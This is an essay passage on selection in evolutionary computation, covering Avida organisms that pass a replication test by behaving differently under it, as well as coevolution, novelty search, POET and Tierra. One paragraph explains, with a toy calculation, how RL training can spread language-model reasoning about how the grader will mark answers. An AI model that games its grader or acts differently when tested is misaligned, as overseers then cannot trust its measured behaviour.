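A hypothetical program has 20 necessary lines, and any change to one of them breaks it. Crossover replaces one random line in 70% of copies, so only 30% of copies work. A second program has the same 20 lines plus 80 inert ones. Its score is identical, but crossover hits a necessary line only one time in five, so 86% of its copies work. With 980 inert lines, the figure is 98.6%. Each extra inert line helps less than the one before but still helps, so on this account programs should keep getting longer.

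The protection depends on how the variation operator works. If every line has its own fixed chance of mutating, padding the program doesn't protect the 20 lines that matter. Protection is also probably not the only reason programs grow. At most scores, there are far more long programs than short ones, so random changes alone tend to make programs longer.

Evolution strategies favour robust solutions for a different reason. Their update follows the average score of noisy copies of the parent, rather than the parent's own score. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging multiplies the height of a bell-shaped peak of width $s$ by $s/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$ for each weight. For a single weight with noise of 0.5, a peak of height 2 and width 0.1 averages 0.39, while a peak of height 1 and width 1 averages 0.89. With noise of 0.01, the averages are 1.99 and 1.00, so the broad peak is no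 longer preferred. An evolution strategy climbs from wherever it starts, so it may not find the better of two distant peaks. The candidates have no descendants, so robust lineages can't outgrow fragile ones. Instead, the designer made robustness part of the objective by adding the noise, perhaps without meaning to.

Traits can also spread because they happen to correlate with a high score. The selection term of the Price equation contains only the covariance between trait and score, so a useless trait becomes more common as long as high scorers tend to have it. Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a single model to make its well-rewarded answers more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to measure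 the training pressures that make a trait more common.

The parallel with the Price equation is clearest when the model's answers are treated as the population. Suppose 10% of the answers include reasoning about how the grader will mark them, and these earn an average reward of 0.8, against 0.5 for the rest. If training reweights the answers in proportion to reward, their share rises to about 15% in one round, even though the grader never reads the reasoning. *Physics of RL* explores this kind of case with a mathematical toy model in which reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate by the end, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. This may be because thinking about the grader helps on many tasks, while a trick suited to one task earns nothing on the others. A toy model can't show how strong the effect is in real training.

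### Organisms that behaved differently under test

In the cases so far, selection raised a score, but Charles Ofria tried to use a test to keep replication speed from rising. He wanted to know how the small self-copying programs in a system called Avida evolve when mutation rates are high. The programs could gain an advantage by becoming robust to mutations or by performing tasks that made their code run faster, which let them replicate faster. To study robustness alone, he had to block the second route.

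Ofria set the system to pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. The system deleted mutants that replicated faster than their parents and returned the rest to the population. This should have kept replication rates from ever improving, but after a while they began to climb.

Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some variants had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

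Ofria next used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Organisms now performed the useful tasks at random, only some of the time. One that did a task half the time could skip it during the test, pass, and go on to replicate faster than its ancestors.

A rough calculation that ignores any later tests shows why selection favors that gamble. If the half-time task multiplies an organism's descendants by 1.5 per generation relative to its ancestors, this advantage compounds, while the one test halves the expected number of descendants only once. The mutant therefore has 0.75 times as many expected descendants as an unchanged organism after one generation, 1.125 times as many after two, and about 29 times as many after ten.

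The filter itself created the selection for passing it. Suppose a thousand mutants replicate faster than their parents, and just one of them stops replicating on the test inputs. The filter deletes the other 999, leaving that one without fast competitors. Stopping on those inputs gave no advantage before Ofria introduced the test, but afterwards it was the only way for a fast replicator to survive.

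A filter selects for evasion only if an organism's chance of getting past it depends on an inherited trait. In Ofria's first test, that trait was the response to a particular set of inputs, and in his second it was how often the organism performed a task. If a filter instead missed one fast mutant in a hundred by chance, the descendants of those it missed would be no better at passing the next test than other fast mutants.

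Randomising a test sometimes solves the problem completely. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by reversing whatever had happened last time. Once they randomised the order, that trick stopped working and the networks had to learn. Ofria's organisms could still get around his randomised test because it covered only a sample of their behaviour, and what they did outside it affected how many copies they left.

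Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors, so there was no separate test to pass. This was possible because he could measure exactly the quantity he wanted to limit, and could do so in the environment where it mattered.

### Natural selection inside artificial selection

Sims's falling towers were a product of artificial selection, even though he didn't want them. The program copied them because his rule ranked them first. A pigeon breeder whose prize chicks can't break out of their shells has likewise selected for something he didn't intend.

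Robustness and protective code spread even though no rule compares candidates on either, because lineages that have them leave more working descendants. This fits the definition of natural selection. Channon and Damper attribute everything that emerges beyond a score's specification to natural selection, but that is too broad for evolution strategies, whose tolerance for noise comes from the designer's formula.

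In a genetic algorithm, this natural selection has little effect. A program full of protective code still leaves no offspring if it scores in the bottom half, so the effect matters mostly between candidates whose scores are close or whose copies break at very different rates. It also depends on settings the designer controls, such as the mutation rate and whether the best candidate survives unchanged.

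Natural selection had much more room to act in Avida, because the programs copied themselves and Ofria's filter only added artificial selection on top. Faster replication was an advantage in every generation without any score to reward it, so each gap in the filter gave natural selection another way to raise the replication rate he was trying to hold constant.

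## Competitive coevolution: fitness that depends on rivals

In *competitive coevolution*, candidates earn their scores by playing against each other or against a second population that is also evolving, so a candidate's score can fall because its opponents have improved. By contrast, if fitness is the number of ones in a bit string, a string with eight ones scores eight no matter what other strings are in the population. Fitness in competitive coevolution is partly endogenous because the designer writes the rules of the contest and decides what a win is worth, but the population supplies the opponents, and nobody can specify in advance how hard they will be to beat.

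### Fitness as a function of the population

Suppose a population contains several types that meet at random. Let $x_j$ be the share of type $j$, and let $A_{ij}$ be the payoff to type $i$ when it meets type $j$. The average payoff to type $i$ is then

$$f_i(x)=\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j.$$

If every entry in a row of $A$ is the same, the payoff does not depend on the opponent, like the fixed score in an ordinary genetic algorithm. Otherwise, fitness is *frequency-dependent*, meaning it changes with the make-up of the population.

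Evolutionary game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such populations, usually treats payoffs as growth rates. If the number of type $i$ grows at the rate $f_i$, its share of the population grows at the rate by which $f_i$ exceeds the population average $\bar f=\sum_i x_i f_i$:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\big(f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\big).$$

This is the *replicator equation*, the main subject of Hofbauer and Sigmund's survey *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003). The equation models selection without mutation, so a type that is absent at the start never appears.

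The standard example is the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals meet over a resource worth $V$. Hawks fight for it, while doves back down if attacked. Two doves share the resource, and a hawk takes all of it from a dove. When two hawks fight, the winner gets $V$ and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by $C$, so each gets $(V-C)/2$ on average. With $V=2$ and $C=4$, two hawks average $-1$ each, two doves average $1$ each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets $2$ while the dove gets $0$.

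| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

(A payoff adds to or subtracts from a background rate of reproduction, which is why it can be negative.)

If a share $h$ of the population are hawks, a hawk averages a payoff of $-h+2(1-h)=2-3h$ and a dove averages $1-h$. Hawks therefore do better than doves when they make up less than half of the population, and worse when they make up more. The replicator equation becomes $dh/dt=h(1-h)(1-2h)$, so any population that contains both types moves towards half hawks and half doves.

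The average payoff is $1-2h^2$, which is 1 in a population of doves and 0.5 at the even mix. A few hawks that arrive among doves thus start a process that halves the average payoff, even though selection favours the more successful type at every moment. This can't happen with a fixed score. Once fitness depends on the population, Fisher's theorem needs a second term. In continuous time,

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt}=\mathrm{Var}(f)+\sum_i x_i\frac{df_i}{dt}.$$

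When 10% of the population are hawks, the first term is about 0.058. But the spread of hawks lowers the payoff of both hawks and doves, so the second term is about −0.086 and the average falls at a rate of 0.029.

Some games do behave like a fixed score. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that if both parties to every meeting get the same payoff, each mix of strategies that a population returns to after a small disturbance is a local peak of average payoff. In a contest over a fixed prize, by contrast, whatever one side gains the other loses. The average score stays the same however much the contestants improve, so it can't be used to detect improvement.

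The outcome also depends on the selection operator. Suppose every member of a large population plays Hawk–Dove against every other, and a program then deletes the lower-scoring half and replaces each survivor with two copies. If 20% are hawks, they outscore the doves, so all of them survive and make up 40% of the next generation and 80% of the one after. The doves then outscore them, and hawks fall to 60% and then to 20%, where the cycle starts again. The population never settles at half hawks, even though the payoff table hasn't changed.

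The outcome also depends on who meets whom. If there are two populations and animals meet only members of the other one, the even mix becomes unstable under the replicator equation. The population that starts with more hawks ends up all hawks, and the other ends up all doves. Hofbauer and Sigmund report more generally that when two populations play each other, no mixture of strategies is an attractor.

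### Sorting networks and their parasites

The best-known engineering use of coevolution comes from Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. Hillis wanted to evolve sorting networks that could sort any sixteen numbers with as few comparisons as possible. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. People had reduced the number of comparisons from 65 in 1962 to 63 in 1964, and then to 62 and 60 in 1969.

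Hillis began with a fixed standard, scoring each network by the share of test lists it sorted correctly. His program kept 65,536 networks on a grid, deleted the lower-scoring half in each generation and mated the survivors with near neighbours. The best network it found needed 65 comparisons, no better than the design from 1962. One or a few solutions usually spread over the whole grid early in a run, and progress then stopped. The tests also became too easy, with nearly every network passing most of them after a few generations, so selection had little variation in scores to act on.

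He then added a second population, the parasites, each a set of 10 to 20 test lists. Each parasite tested the network on its own grid square. The network's score depended on how many of the lists it sorted, and the parasite scored one point for each list the network got wrong. Both populations evolved by the same procedure. The best network now needed 61 comparisons, one more than the record.

The parasites helped because a flawed design attracts more of them as it becomes more common. Suppose that 60% of the networks in one area fail on the same list. A parasite that carries this list scores on 60% of the squares there, so its descendants spread, and the flaw begins to hurt the networks that have it. Once networks without the flaw have taken over, the list no longer scores and other lists replace it. Populations tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations with fixed tests, but showed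 no sign of it after tens of thousands with parasites.

The drop from 65 to 61 probably overstates the effect of the parasites on selection itself. A few well-chosen tests take less computing than many random ones, so Hillis could run the coevolving populations for more generations. Both figures are also the best results found, not averages over matched runs, although he reports that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster. He also gave the networks in every run a head start by supplying the 32 comparisons with which most of the best known designs begin.

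The networks and parasites also had no influence over what counts as sorting. The parasites' evolution only changed which tests the networks faced in each generation. A network that correctly sorts every list of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any list of sixteen values, so 65,536 tests are enough to establish whether it works.

Parasites can also become too good. If every network fails every test, all score zero and selection stops, as it does when the tests are too easy. Researchers call this *disengagement*. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes making parasites less virulent, and its experiments on sorting networks suggest this can help. Experimenters can use this remedy only because they decide what a parasite is rewarded for.

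### Creatures fighting over a cube

Karl Sims, whose creatures had evolved to fall over when he scored them for speed, bred another set in 1994 to fight over a cube. Two creatures started on opposite sides of it and had eight simulated seconds to gain control. If they finished at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the cube, the first one's score was

$$1+\frac{d_2-d_1}{d_1+d_2},$$

and the second one's was the same with the distances exchanged. A creature that ended one unit away while its opponent ended three units away scored 1.5, and the opponent scored 0.5. A creature could therefore gain by reaching the cube or by keeping its opponent from it. If both were touching the cube, the one that surrounded it more scored higher. Sims had learned from the earlier creatures, and made tall ones start further back so that they couldn't win by toppling onto the cube.

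Sims also had to decide which creatures would compete against each other. With a typical population of 300, matching every creature against every other takes 44,850 contests per generation. Pairing them at random takes only 150, but then a creature's score depends heavily on which opponent it happens to get. Sims got his most interesting results by having all the creatures face the top scorer of the previous generation. In most runs he used two species, and each creature competed only against the best of the other species. The top fifth of each species survived and had offspring in proportion to their scores. The program held the size of each species constant, so neither could drive the other extinct.

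In some runs, one species learned to reach the cube and the other never learned to counter it. In others, the two species traded the lead many times. Some creatures pushed their opponents away, some covered the cube with their bodies, and some moved it and followed. When Sims later matched the best creatures from different runs, the overall winner was a two-armed creature that batted the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. It only narrowly beat an arm-like creature that tracked the cube with light sensors. Most creatures behaved much the same way whatever their opponents did.

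The two scores in a match always average 1, so they couldn't show progress, and Sims judged the results by eye. His results show that a contest can produce varied strategies that nobody specified, but not that contests do this better than a fixed score would, because he had no common measure for comparing the two.

To keep processors from standing idle, his program abandoned the few slowest simulations at the end of each generation and gave the creatures in them a score of zero. This rule had nothing to do with the contest, so a body that took too long to simulate could die out without losing.

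### Core War with a language model

In the programming game Core War (1984), short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. The machine runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Warriors can write anywhere in the memory, including over each other's code, and a warrior dies when it has no running processes left. Some warriors bomb the memory with instructions that kill whatever runs them, some search for the enemy, and some copy themselves into many places to be harder to kill.

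In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and revise warriors. The title refers to the hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving just to hold their own against other evolving species. In each round, the system evolves a new champion to fight all earlier champions at once. In a battle of $N$ warriors, $N$ points are spread evenly over the running time, and the surviving warriors split each step's points equally. If one of two warriors kills the other halfway through, it scores 1.5 and the loser scores 0.5.

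As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of these warriors, 283 lost to or tied with at least one of the resulting specialists. But the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9% of them, so most could beat a particular opponent but few others.

The researchers then ran the method for many rounds from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. This outside test could show progress, which the scores inside the contest could not. Later champions beat or tied with more of the human warriors on average. One of the strongest, which the paper presents as an example, beat or tied with 84.5% of them. Champions from separate runs also came to perform more alike against the same opponents, though their code stayed as different as before. This convergence was weak and appeared only when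 the researchers pooled many runs.

Frequency dependence also makes coevolving populations cycle. When rock is common, paper spreads, then scissors, then rock again. A population can also lose its defence against scissors once scissors have disappeared, because the defence no longer gives a fitness advantage and mutation can then destroy it. Kumar and colleagues counted the trios of champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Their number fell by 77% when each new warrior had to compete against as many as ten earlier champions instead of only the latest.

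The old champions, however, no longer evolve. Within a round, each new warrior faces a fixed set of opponents, and its expected score doesn't depend on the other warriors evolving alongside it. Each round is therefore an ordinary search with a fixed fitness function, and only the step from one round to the next resembles an arms race. This resemblance weakens with time, since by the tenth round the newest champion is only one opponent in ten. Kumar and colleagues suggest that future work could let many warriors evolve together in a shared ecosystem.

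### Is an arms race natural selection?

The experimenters made nearly all of the four decisions in these three systems, but the opponents came from evolution.

| Decision | Sorting networks | Cube contests | Core War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is copied | The top half by score | The top fifth, in proportion to score | Warriors drawn at random from an archive of the best |
| Who is removed | The bottom half | The other four fifths | A warrior that a newcomer of the same kind outscores |
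| How variants arise | Crossover and mutation | Mutation and mating | Rewriting by a language model |
| What is scarce | Squares on the grid | Places in each species | Places in the archive |
| Where opponents come from | The other population, on the same square | The other species' last champion | Frozen champions of earlier rounds |

On one view, competitive coevolution is artificial selection with a criterion that changes as rivals evolve. Taylor distinguishes the contests of Hillis and Sims from worlds with natural selection, and points out that the organisms in these contests cannot develop new games of their own. Thomas Ray, the biologist who built Tierra, makes the same distinction. His *Coevolution* (1996) treats Hillis's and Sims's systems as an advance on scoring each candidate in isolation, but he reserves the heading *Natural Selection* (1996) for worlds in which organisms evolve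 freely, without an engineering goal.

On the opposite view, it may seem odd to call this selection artificial if the term requires an outsider to choose the winners, because the contestants' own behaviour determines who wins. No experimenter identified the hard lists for the parasites, or decided that batting the cube aside should beat covering it. Each strategy's success depended on what its rivals were doing, as with predators and prey. Sims contrasted his contests with optimisation, in which the measure of success stays constant and depends only on the individual being tested.

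But when a parasite beats a sorting network, the win only produces a number, which the program then uses to decide what to delete. Winning is more directly tied to reproduction for a fox, which removes a rabbit from the population by catching it and can use the meat to produce cubs.

One test for artificial selection is whether the experimenter could change who reproduces without changing anything that happens to the contestants. Sims could have subtracted every score from 2 and left the arena, the cube and the eight seconds unchanged. The same fights would then have produced different parents, and he would presumably have bred creatures that kept away from the cube. This isn't possible in the energy world of Bedau and Packard's foragers. To favour different agents, the designer would have to alter the food, the energy used in moving or the conditions for giving birth, which would also change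 what happens to the agents. By this test, all three contests are artificial selection, while the fights in Geb, a virtual world whose agents kill and mate without any score, are part of natural selection.

The test also distinguishes frequency-dependent fitness from endogenous fitness. Spiegelman's RNA molecules underwent natural selection in a test tube even if each type's doubling time did not depend on which other types were present. The sorting networks' fitness was strongly frequency-dependent, but a person wrote the rule that determined it. A contest therefore makes the standard harder to predict, but doesn't by itself stop the designer from choosing the parents.

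Papers use the terms "endogenous" and "exogenous" differently. In *Genetic Programming and CO-Evolution with Exogenous Fitness in an Artificial Life Environment* (1999), Waters and Sheppard evolved programs for virtual bugs that fight in a commercial computer game. They called the game's own score "endogenous" and the bonuses they added for particular acts, such as hitting an enemy with a missile, "exogenous". In Mitchell and Forrest's usage, both are exogenous because people wrote both functions. The bugs did stop self-destructive acts such as firing missiles with their shields up, but the game's score alone gave disappointing results, so Waters and Sheppard changed which actions were rewarded.

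Contestants can still evolve behaviour that defeats the purpose of a contest. Waters and Sheppard describe earlier work by Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack on the "mediocre stable state", in which rivals that can avoid each other stop improving. Ficici and Pollack compared it to soldiers in the First World War who put on ritual shows of force that satisfied their commanders and put nobody at much risk. The players had evolved this behaviour themselves, but the experimenters could end it by changing the game. They introduced a three-player version in which two players tried to cooperate against an opponent, and this pushed the players towards better solutions.

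## Selection by minimal criteria, novelty and diversity

In the contests of Hillis and Sims, candidates had to outscore others to reproduce. Some evolutionary methods do not use a single ranking from worst to best, although a program still copies and deletes all the candidates. The designer then decides less about what counts as success, but must still choose which differences between candidates matter.

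### Viability evolution

Darwin used "struggle for existence" both for two hungry dogs competing for food and for a plant facing drought at the edge of a desert. A dog's success depends on how it compares with its rival, while the plant's survival doesn't depend on how well its neighbours cope. Mattiussi and Floreano (2003) argued in *Viability Evolution* that evolutionary algorithms nearly always model the first kind of struggle, and they designed one that can model the second.

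Their algorithm removes whatever falls outside set limits. Suppose the candidates are designs for an amplifier, with limits on cost, gain and noise. If $v_c(x)$ is the value of characteristic $c$ for design $x$, and $V_c(t)$ is the range allowed at time $t$, the design survives as long as

$$v_c(x)\in V_c(t)\quad\text{for every } c.$$

In the version without ranking, all survivors have the same number of offspring, and the program deletes individuals at random if the population gets too large. The designer does not have to decide how much extra noise a gain in amplification is worth, as a single score would require.

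The limits start out loose and then tighten. In one small demonstration, Mattiussi and Floreano began with 100 random candidates, set the limits so that all of them passed, and then tightened the limits in seven steps. If the limits tighten too fast, the population goes extinct. They consider the possibility of extinction an advantage, because an algorithm that always copies the best half returns candidates even when none are good.

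Maesani, Fernando and Floreano (2014), in *Artificial Evolution by Viability Rather than Competition*, tested a version of the viability method that tightens the limits for survival until a set fraction of the population dies, then lets the population recover. They ran it 50 times on each of ten mathematical problems and compared it with a genetic algorithm that used tournaments of two. The viability method ended with more distinct solutions on nine problems and about as many on the tenth, but its runs took longer.

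Some of that advantage probably came from a separate rule that favoured small families, where a family is all the descendants of one founder. To choose a parent, the program picked a family with a probability inversely proportional to its size, then picked a random member. If a family of one and a family of nine remain, the lone individual is 81 times as likely to be picked as any given member of the larger family. When Maesani and colleagues added this rule to the genetic algorithm too, the viability method kept a significant lead on only four problems.

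The designer of such a system chooses the limits, how fast they tighten and any family rule. The population determines which of the many designs within the limits become common. These designs differ in fitness even though the program never ranks them. Without a family rule, designs whose mutated copies usually stay within the limits leave more descendants. Robust candidates have the same advantage in genetic algorithms, but here no score can outweigh it.

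### Novelty search

A score for closeness to a goal can lead a population into a dead end, a problem researchers call *deception*. In a maze, for instance, a robot may have to move away from the exit before it can reach it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried ignoring the goal and scoring each candidate by how much its behaviour differed from what had come before. The score is the average distance to the $k$ most similar behaviours:

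$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of $x$ among the current population and an archive of past individuals that were very novel when they appeared. The archive makes the population less likely to return to earlier behaviours.

In the main experiment, a neural network steered a simulated robot through a maze, using six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. One version scored each robot by how close to the goal it stopped. The novelty version compared robots only by the squared distance between their final positions. Both versions evolved the networks with the same settings. The harder of two mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal.

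| Selection in the hard maze | Runs that solved it, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 3 |
| Random | 4 |
| Novelty | 39 |

The successful novelty runs tested about 35,000 robots on average, out of a limit of 250,000 per run. On the easier maze, selecting for closeness and selecting for novelty both succeeded every time, but novelty needed about a third as many tests.

Part of this success came from a well-chosen behaviour measure, since reaching the goal means stopping in a particular place. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could score as novel by wandering off in new directions outside the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection for closeness to the goal solved it in 2. When they described each robot's behaviour by its distance from the goal alone, novelty search solved the original hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs,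 presumably because robots in quite different parts of the maze looked the same.

Recording 200 positions along each robot's path worked about as well as recording only the last one. Describing final positions crudely, with a grid of just 16 squares, also worked, but the program needed about three times as many tests.

The designer therefore chooses which differences count, but a behaviour's novelty depends on the rest of the population, which makes fitness strongly frequency-dependent. With $k=3$, a robot that stops 10 units from each of its three nearest neighbours scores 100. If three others then stop within one unit of that place, the same behaviour scores at most 1.

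Natural selection can also favour traits that help only while they are rare, and Lehman and colleagues list this among the forces that make species diverge. A rare colour might help a fish because predators look for the common one, whereas in novelty search rarity helps only because the program rewards it. An experimenter could reverse the reward formula and breed for conformity without changing anything the robots do in the maze.

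### MAP-Elites

Novelty search doesn't try to make any particular behaviour work well. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune's MAP-Elites, introduced in 2015, searches for good performance and variety together. Suppose the candidates are walking robots. The designer picks two features, such as height and weight, and divides each into ten ranges, which gives a grid of 100 cells. The program then repeats a short cycle:

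1. Pick a random occupied cell and make a mutated copy of the robot in it.
2. Measure the copy's height, weight and walking speed.
3. Put the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. Otherwise, discard it.

With MAP-Elites, a tall, heavy robot can survive even if it is slower than every small one. Kumar and colleagues used this method to keep their archive of Core War warriors.

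The designer chooses the features, the cell size and the score within each cell, while the population determines which cells are occupied and how good a newcomer must be to enter one. Because the program picks parents evenly from the occupied cells, a lineage also supplies more parents when it spreads into new cells. If 60 cells are occupied and one lineage holds 30 of them, it supplies half the parents, even if all its robots are slow. Dividing the weight scale more finely would change how many copies some lineages leave without changing how any robot walks.

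The features don't have to come directly from a person. In AURORA, a method that Antoine Cully published in 2019, a neural network learns to compress recordings of each robot's behaviour into a few numbers, which then serve as the coordinates. Faldor, Lange and Cully went further in *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025) by evolving the competition rule itself. A neural network decides which candidates stay, using their scores and behaviours, and an outer evolutionary loop adjusts that network. Even when the outer loop rewarded only high scores, the evolved rules kept the populations diverse. People still chose what the outer loop rewarded, so evolving the rule moved the designer's decision up a level. (Other systems ask a language model which candidates are interesting.)

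### Mazes and solvers

A *minimal criterion* is a pass-or-fail condition for reproducing, with no ranking among those that pass. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolve mazes alongside neural networks that try to solve them, and each population sets the criterion for the other. As *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) summarises the rules, a network can reproduce only if it solves at least one maze in the current population, and a maze can reproduce only if at least one network solves it.

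A single run produced many different maze layouts and successful paths, and the mazes became more complex. The program needed no archive or measure of behaviour. If a mutation adds a wall to a maze, the new maze can reproduce only if some solver can get through it. A mutant solver can then qualify to reproduce by solving that maze, even if it fails on every older one.

These rules don't favour complexity. The mazes probably become more complex because they start out simple, so random changes have more room to make them more complex than to make them simpler. The criterion only ensures that at least one solver can solve each maze. It also allows every solver to qualify by solving the same easy maze. A later version of the method prevents this with a resource limit, which caps how many solvers can qualify on each maze, so the rest have to solve a different one.

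The designer still writes both conditions, decides how genes encode a maze, and has to start with some solvers that can already solve a maze, or nothing would reproduce. The population determines what an individual must do to meet those conditions. A new solver might qualify easily at one point in a run and fail at another because the mazes have changed.

### POET

POET, an algorithm that builds on the maze method, also trains its agents. It maintains a set of obstacle courses, each paired with an agent, which is a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. It creates new courses by changing the gaps, stumps or roughness of existing courses that their paired agents can already handle fairly well. It rejects new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current agents, and gives priority to those least like earlier courses. When the set is full, it removes the oldest courses.

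Between these rounds, an evolution strategy trains every agent on its own course. The program also tests agents on each other's courses, and if one does better than the agent already there, a copy of it replaces that agent. In one case, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on one knee. The program moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to walk upright. With this better gait, the copy later replaced the original on the flat course. When the original was trained for longer on flat ground alone, it kept shuffling. This is another example of deception, since small changes to a shuffling gait don't lead to a better one. The designer did not have to know that stumps would help.

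The researchers tested the value of this route by training new networks from scratch, with the same evolution strategy, on hard courses that POET had created and solved. These networks typically stopped in front of an obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. Runs without transfers between courses also produced no solutions to the hardest kind of course.

People still write the reward for walking, which is the same on every course, and set the range of acceptable difficulty. The evolving courses determine which problems the agents face and in what order. *POET* notes that truly open-ended evolution would also require the environments to change, ultimately including the reward function.

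*Enhanced POET* (2020) also lets the population affect how the program measures the difference between two courses. The original program compared their obstacle settings, which people had chosen. The newer one compares how the agents rank on each course. If agents A, B and C finish in that order on both a course with gaps and a course with stumps, the program treats the courses as equivalent. If the order reverses on one of them, it treats them as very different. The measure can therefore change as new agents evolve, although people wrote the rule that turns rankings into distances.

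### Whether a minimal criterion imitates nature

Supporters of minimal criteria often point out that nature sets no target, and that an organism only has to live long enough to reproduce. *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) presents the criterion as an alternative to the usual abstraction of evolution, which is based on competition. The comparison with nature has some merit, since Lehman and colleagues trace the creativity of natural evolution to the many ways organisms can meet the demands of reproduction, such as by getting their energy from sunlight, iron or ammonia.

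Organisms that live long enough to reproduce don't all reproduce equally. If one type leaves two surviving offspring per individual and another leaves three, both meet the criterion, yet after ten generations the second has about 58 times as many descendants. A pass-or-fail criterion doesn't measure that difference. Maesani and colleagues accept that nature combines elimination with competition for scarce resources, and suggest that their algorithm could let some viable individuals reproduce at higher rates.

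One reply is that leaving out competition may be useful. Lehman and Stanley draw on a disputed view in biology, held by Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch among others, that selection doesn't drive most of the growth in complexity and can hold it back. In Gould's version, life began near the lowest complexity at which a cell can reproduce, so random change could only extend the range upwards. Strong selection can limit this growth by removing intermediate forms that are worse than their parents but could have led to something better.

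This is a reasonable defence of minimal criteria as a search method, but it doesn't show that they imitate nature. Dropping differences in reproductive rate removes much of what natural selection does among organisms that can all reproduce. The criterion also has to exclude some candidates. Soros and colleagues varied its strictness in an artificial world called Chromaria, and evolution stagnated both when it was extremely strict and when they relaxed it completely.

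Mattiussi and Floreano identify another difference that adding reproductive rates would not remove. An organism that can't survive dies without anyone checking it, whereas their program has to compare each candidate with the limits and delete those that fail. A really creative solution might also change what it takes to survive, but a candidate amplifier can't change the limits on noise or cost. They conclude that the conditions for survival can come entirely from within a population only if its individuals are completely autonomous, and that truly open-ended evolution may require experimenters to give up control over the outcome.

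## Programs that copy themselves

A *self-replicator* is a program or agent that carries out its own copying. Candidate amplifiers and walking robots in an archive have no part in their own copying, and even the energy foragers relied on the simulator to produce each child. A self-replicator inherits its copying instructions along with everything else, so mutation can improve or break them, and other programs may be able to use them too.

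### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, introduced Tierra, a simulated computer with a shared memory of 60,000 instructions. He started it with a single program, an *ancestor* of 80 instructions that he had written by hand. Every program has its own simulated processor, and the system gives each a short turn to run. A program can read and execute code anywhere in memory, but it can write only in its own block and in one other block that it requests for a child.

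Ordinary machine code refers to places in memory by number, and a mutation in such a number usually ruins the program. Tierra instead uses *templates*, which are sequences of the marks 0 and 1. Two of its 32 instructions serve only as these marks. A jump followed by the marks 0011 goes to the nearest place with the opposite marks, 1100. Marks make up 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions.

The ancestor copies itself as follows:

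1. It finds the templates at its beginning (1111) and end (1110) and subtracts their addresses to get its length.
2. It requests a free block of that length.
3. It calls its copy procedure, which starts at the template 1100 and copies the program one instruction at a time.
4. It divides. The child gets its own processor, and the parent goes back to step 2.

The first copy takes 839 steps, and each later copy takes 813. The system flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied and also flips bits at random throughout the memory.

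When programs fill about 80% of the memory, a routine called the *reaper* starts to remove them. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper removes the program at the top. A program moves up one place when it makes an error and down one when it successfully executes either of two difficult instructions. The chance of death therefore rises mainly with age. About 375 copies of the ancestor fill the memory, which Ray called the soup. After that, a program typically reproduces once before it dies.

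Parasites appeared within the first few million steps. One flipped bit turns the ancestor's 1100 into 1110, the template that marks the end of the program. The mutant measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much, so its child has no copy procedure. When the child calls for one, the search continues into neighbouring memory and finds another program's. The host loses nothing directly, but the parasite multiplies faster because it has only about half as much to copy. Once hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches fail, the resulting errors move the parasites up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. Ray saw the two populations rise and fall in cycles, as predators and prey do.

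Some programs of 79 instructions were immune to a parasite of 45 instructions. When Ray placed the parasite between two of them, it made a few copies and died out. Parasites of 51 instructions later overcame this immunity. *Hyperparasites* exploited the parasites themselves. When a parasite runs a hyperparasite's copy procedure, the procedure doesn't return control. It loads the hyperparasite's address and length into the parasite's processor, which then makes copies of the hyperparasite from that point on. Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct. Next came programs of 61 instructions that could copy themselves only next to similar programs. They were followed by cheaters of 27 instructions, which intercepted what the neighbours passed to each other.

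Parasites also affected how many sizes of host could coexist. Ray turned mutation off and started a soup with hosts of 20 sizes, and eight sizes remained after 30 million steps. When he repeated this with one type of parasite added, 15 remained after about as many steps. This was a single comparison, but it is consistent with parasites holding back whichever host is most common.

### Two flipped bits

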